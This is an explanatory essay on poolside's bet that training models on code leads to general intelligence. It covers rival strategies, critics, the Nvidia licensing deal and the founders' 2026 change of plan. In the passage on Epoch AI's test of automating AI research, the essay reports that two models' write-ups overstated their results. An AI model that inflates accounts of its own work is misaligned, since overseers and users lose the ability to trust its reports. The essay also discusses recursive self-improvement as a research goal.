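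XS.2 was the best of the four models at writing code, but Qwen3.5 beat it on all five general and maths tests that poolside reported. The models differ in too many ways for these results to refute Warner's argument, but they don't support it.

Neither poolside's technical report nor the S 2.1 launch page gives the finished models' scores for general knowledge or for fields such as law and medicine. The most useful comparison would be one model's general scores before and after reinforcement learning on code, and poolside has not published that either.

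The closest thing to a broader test of S 2.1 is Toolathlon, in which agents carry out tasks across many kinds of applications. S 2.1 scored 49.7%, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 75.6%. S 2.1 had easily beaten DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max on DeepSWE, but its lead in coding did not carry over to Toolathlon, where the DeepSeek model scored 55.9%. The DeepSeek model's much greater size may explain that result.

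Poolside also gave S 2.1 an old problem from Paul Erdős and colleagues, about whether certain products of whole numbers are equal in only finitely many cases. The model proved in 68 minutes that there are infinitely many. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the problem in January 2026, after S 2.1's training data ended, but S 2.1's solution was different. The proof shows real mathematical ability, but poolside had trained the model on maths as well as code, so we can't tell from this result how much of that ability came from coding.

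One of S 2.1's known faults is a small failure to transfer skills, even within coding. When it works in another company's software, where the tools differ slightly from poolside's, it sometimes fails to follow the new instructions and uses the tools as if they were poolside's. It usually recovers after an error message.

Poolside now also makes a different argument for code. In the technical report, it calls code "the most general medium for expressing and verifying solutions to structured problems". On the launch page for the first two models, it argues that an agent that can write software can build its own tools instead of relying on a fixed set. This argument requires only that an agent can do a great deal of other work by writing programs, not that coding improves reasoning elsewhere. It is more plausible, but it leaves out work whose results no program can check, such as deciding whether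 legal advice is sound.

### From unusual bet to standard practice

Warner and Kant bet on reinforcement learning in April 2023, when much of the industry was focused on larger models and more text. They were right about its importance. Lambert links the large improvement in language models since late 2024 to heavy use of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Other researchers developed similar methods for code. *RLEF*, for example, used the results of running programs to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and reported large gains in competitive programming.

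By 2026 the approach was common. Nvidia used checkable rewards in several kinds of environment to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax describes using checkable rewards or other credible feedback for coding, office work, reasoning and general knowledge. These companies used the method without adopting Warner's view that software should come first, so its success doesn't settle whether that view is right.

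Most human work has no tests to run, so the founders have a second bet. In their joint statement, Warner and Kant propose using reinforcement learning to recover the reasoning behind existing writing, by having a model try different lines of thought that might explain the text. If that worked, poolside could train models to reason about almost any subject. In July 2026 the company presented S 2.1 as evidence for its bet on coding and said it was still developing the second bet.

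## Rival routes to AGI, the critics, and the founders' change of plan in 2026

Poolside's larger competitors also train models by running code, but most of them never put software first. Chain of Thought introduced its 2025 interview with Warner and Kant by asking whether the prevailing approach to AGI was missing "deep, focused specialization". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly bet that the prevailing approach doesn't need such specialization.

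### One general model that also codes

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes close to a direct test of a coding-specific approach against a general-purpose one. OpenAI's researchers trained its o1 model further on coding and gave it hand-designed strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The resulting model, o1-ioi, placed in the 49th percentile under contest rules and reached gold-medal level only when the researchers let it submit many more answers. A later general-purpose model, o3, reached gold-medal level within the normal limits and without the special strategies. The researchers concluded that the robust path was "scaling general-purpose reinforcement learning, rather than relying on domain-specific techniques".

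This result is weaker evidence against Warner than it looks, because much of o1-ioi's specialisation was in how it chose among its answers, whereas poolside specialises in what its models learn from. o3 was also newer and had more training. The result does fit Warner's 2024 concession that a large enough general model will beat a smaller focused one.

Anthropic also prefers a single model. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, it wrote that reasoning should be "an integrated capability of frontier models rather than a separate model entirely". Google DeepMind introduced Gemini in 2023 as "built from the ground up to be multimodal", with code as one modality alongside text, audio, images and video.

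Warner expected revenue from software to help pay for the pursuit of AGI. His rivals can earn that revenue too without putting software first, because they can sell general models to programmers.

### Coding as a way to automate AI research

Eric Steinberger, who runs the coding company Magic, starts from software as Warner does, but he expects it to lead to AI that builds better AI. In Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, an undated podcast interview, he calls an AI software engineer "the minimum viable AGI, because then it creates everything else". He reasons that a model that is a great software engineer could do everyone's job at Magic, which is building AI. The company could then run many copies to improve its next models, and the methods for keeping them aligned with what people want, without waiting for scarce human researchers.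 He says that if Magic had one Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the design behind modern language models, running on a computer, it could start a million. He admits that he is "simplifying a ton".

This is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better ones, and those help build the next. Warner's argument requires a single model to transfer what it learns from software to fields such as law or biology. Steinberger's requires only that the model be good at AI research, because a successor could have the other abilities. So the experiments in which training on code didn't improve performance in law, finance or medicine don't weaken Steinberger's argument. It depends instead on AI research being mostly software engineering.

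The two positions overlap. Steinberger says that early language models, "especially code models", showed him how a machine might come to reason about any subject. But he thinks the last big problem is reliability on long tasks in every field. His proposed solution, which isn't specific to code, is to let a model use up to a million times more computing on the tokens that matter most.

The large general-purpose laboratories also hold this second position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI might be only a year or two from the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next".

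Epoch AI, a research group, tested part of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, which makes their results a weaker test of invention.

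GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored far above poolside's best model on software tests, but their skill at software didn't make them good at inventing a training method. That counts against the idea that a great software engineer could do everyone's job at an AI company. It is also a difficulty for Warner's argument, because few fields are closer to software than research on training models. Still, this was only one task, and a model that can't invent a method can speed up research by doing the engineering around it, as poolside's own agents did when they made the company's tools faster.

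### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company around his own approach, rejects the starting point that all these companies share, large language models. In 2023 he called them an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his alternative, a system built around a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how the system's own actions will affect it. To plan, the system would predict the outcomes of several courses of action and choose the one that best meets its objectives. It would learn to predict largely by watching, as LeCun thinks infants do.

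He supports this with a rough calculation, which he gave on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. A large language model learned from about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. Most of what people know about the world, he argues, never passes through language. Code is a kind of text, so a larger store of it wouldn't help. (The number of bytes says little about how much a learner can use, since most of what reaches the eye is repetitive.)

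Warner and LeCun disagree partly because they mean different things by AGI. Warner's 2025 definition covers information work, and a model can do a company's accounts without knowing how a glass falls off a table. But LeCun also doubts that language models can plan properly in any field, and that view has become harder to defend. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is hard to see how a model could do a 27-hour job without some form of planning. This supports Warner's argument but has little bearing on LeCun's case about robots, because the tasks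 are done at a computer.

### What people have said about poolside

Little has been published about Warner's argument by name, and most of it is about whether poolside could compete. In 2023 The Information called the company a test of whether a specialised model could beat a general one, and said Warner might be "uniquely positioned" to find out. Two years later Konrad called poolside a "dark horse" that would "seemingly face long odds". The founders told him they had the world's largest code execution environment for training agents. They listed defence, finance and manufacturing among the sectors they served, but gave no sales figures or customer names.

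These are judgements about money, chips and customers. Someone could agree with Konrad about the odds and still think that code is the best place to start, since a small company can choose the most direct route to AGI and still lose to its competitors. Criticism of the idea itself comes from people who were writing about AI in general.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended ones

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the most relevant objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume this ends in superintelligence.

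If they are right about the chasm, Warner chose the domain where progress is fastest but least informative about human work in general, because code has tests, which make it very good for training but unrepresentative of other work.

METR's November report contains the best reply. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which are easy to score, but that they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This doesn't settle the argument, because the gap between the two can grow even as both improve. It also supports Warner only if the improvement on hard-to-score tasks came from training on code, and METR's result can't show that, because laboratories train their models on so much else.

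The same division exists within software. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, was asked in November 2026 whether the world would still need experienced engineers. He answered on *Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026) that engineers still have to know what can be built, what is worth building and which trade-offs to accept, and that the only skill fading is the ability to "sit down and type out the code". He had "trouble imagining" people without technical skills producing software good enough for others to use.

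Willison wasn't discussing Warner, but his list is a problem for the claim that *mastering* software builds general reasoning. Test suites don't score the parts of an engineer's job that most resemble other professions, such as deciding what is worth doing, so reinforcement learning from code execution feedback trains those skills only indirectly. A model could pass every test and still lack the abilities that were supposed to carry over to other fields.

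### The Nvidia deal

On 20 August 2026 Newcomer reported that Nvidia would pay poolside $6 billion for a licence to the Model Factory. Bloomberg and The Information later confirmed the deal, according to Forkast. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of poolside's staff and agreed to invest $1 billion in what remained, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. The licence is non-exclusive, so poolside can sell the same software to others. The Next Web reported that poolside intends to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027 and that its three founders are staying.

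The founders told investors that this was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made to get the staff). That seems legally right, but in practice Nvidia made offers to roughly the whole technical team, since Kant had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 people, himself included, worked in engineering and research. If most of them accept, poolside will own the software that built Laguna but have few of the people who know how to use it.

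Nvidia had made similar deals with the chip companies Groq and Enfabrica. At Groq, the top engineers left and new leaders took over. At poolside, the founders stayed and the staff received the offers. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, described this as the first deal of its kind to run "the other way around", adding, "We're confused too." Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that it wasn't clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee. Nvidia was buying a way to build any kind of model, so the price is weak evidence for or against Warner's theory.

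### What the founders now argue

Poolside has not published the letter to investors, but Latent Space and The Next Web quote it at length. The founders wrote it together, so readers can't tell which ideas are Warner's.

The founders say they chose the right direction in a race whose "capital requirements went vertical". Late in 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300s, Nvidia's latest chips at the time. The cluster was due to start running in January. They had seemed close to raising the money, with commitments of more than $1 billion as of October, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. But they didn't close the round in time and lost the cluster. Kant was probably referring to this cluster at the November 2025 conference, when he described plans for more than 40,000 new Nvidia chips.

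The founders then divide valuable problems into two kinds. "Intelligence bound" problems, such as building software, doing accounts and proving a theorem, are ones a sufficiently capable model can solve by thinking harder. Progress on "experiment bound" problems has to wait for results from the real world. They write that 100,000 of the brightest minds would probably never cure cancer without experiments to learn from. They expect open models to make human-level ability a cheap commodity, and the lasting profits to come from scientific discovery, where a company can own data that nobody else has.

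This leaves much of the original claim intact. Software is still a problem that more intelligence can solve, and the founders still expect coding to come before the rest of knowledge work. They write that revenue comes from coding now and "soon from all of knowledge work". They don't withdraw the idea that skill at software carries over to other work. Putting software, accounting and mathematics in one category makes some transfer among them more plausible, though it doesn't show that any occurs. An AI could also meet Warner's 2025 definition of AGI without running any laboratory experiments.

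The founders have changed their minds about what software generation can lead to. In their earlier joint statement, they planned to extend a model's abilities from software "to all other fields". They now think a large group of fields can't be mastered by reasoning alone, however well a model has learned to reason. They had also expected the software business to pay for the rest of the work, but now expect software to become "a low margin commodity". If human-level ability will soon be cheap, then reaching it first and knowing the fastest route to it are both worth much less.

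The founders now agree with LeCun on one point, that some necessary knowledge comes only from contact with the world. But LeCun wants models to learn how the physical world behaves by observing it, while the founders want experimental results that a model can reason about.

AI research doesn't fit neatly into either of their categories, because writing the code for a new training method takes intelligence, but finding out whether the method works takes an experiment, in the form of a training run. Steinberger's million copies of a great researcher would have to share a limited supply of chips to run those experiments.

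### Was computing power the obstacle?

The founders blame the cost of computing for their change of plan. They believe 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have produced a model that rivalled the frontier in August 2026, but that the next year's frontier would take "far more than an order of magnitude larger cluster". They write that data-centre space and chips under contract had also run short.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a rather different account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in models' capabilities more than greater computing power had. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and outside estimates of these figures had usually been too high.

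A rough calculation shows what that means for a company of poolside's size. Suppose each GB300 sustains $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit training. Then 10,000 of them could complete a run of that size in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

With the lost cluster of 40,000, it would have taken about 29 days. This agrees with the founders' estimate of what they could have built with 10,000 to 20,000 chips. It also suggests that the final training run was not what kept Poolside from reaching the frontier. Poolside already had a cluster of more than 10,000 older chips, but it presumably lacked some of Anthropic's knowledge of how to use them.

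Finding better methods also takes computing power. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas before it commits to one. So the founders may be right that they needed far more computing power, but they may have needed more of it for finding better methods than their talk of ever larger clusters suggests. Kaplan's account also lends some support to Kant's remark in 2025 that one breakthrough could turn the tables. Neither the account nor the remark addresses whether such a breakthrough was more likely to come from a company that began with software.

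Steinberger had described the same gamble. He thought a startup could compete as long as it could afford enough computing power for AGI, even if its rivals had much more. If the price turned out to be $100 billion, he said, "we will not have $100 billion, and that's it."

The founders told their investors that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", and they appear to have announced nothing more definite by early December 2026. Poolside Infrastructure Company, which they spun out in January, is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas. Warner remains at poolside as one of the three founders, but his title is unclear. Atlassian described him as poolside's co-chief executive when it appointed him to its board in September 2025, but The Next Web's report on the Nvidia deal calls Kant the chief executive and gives no title for Warner.
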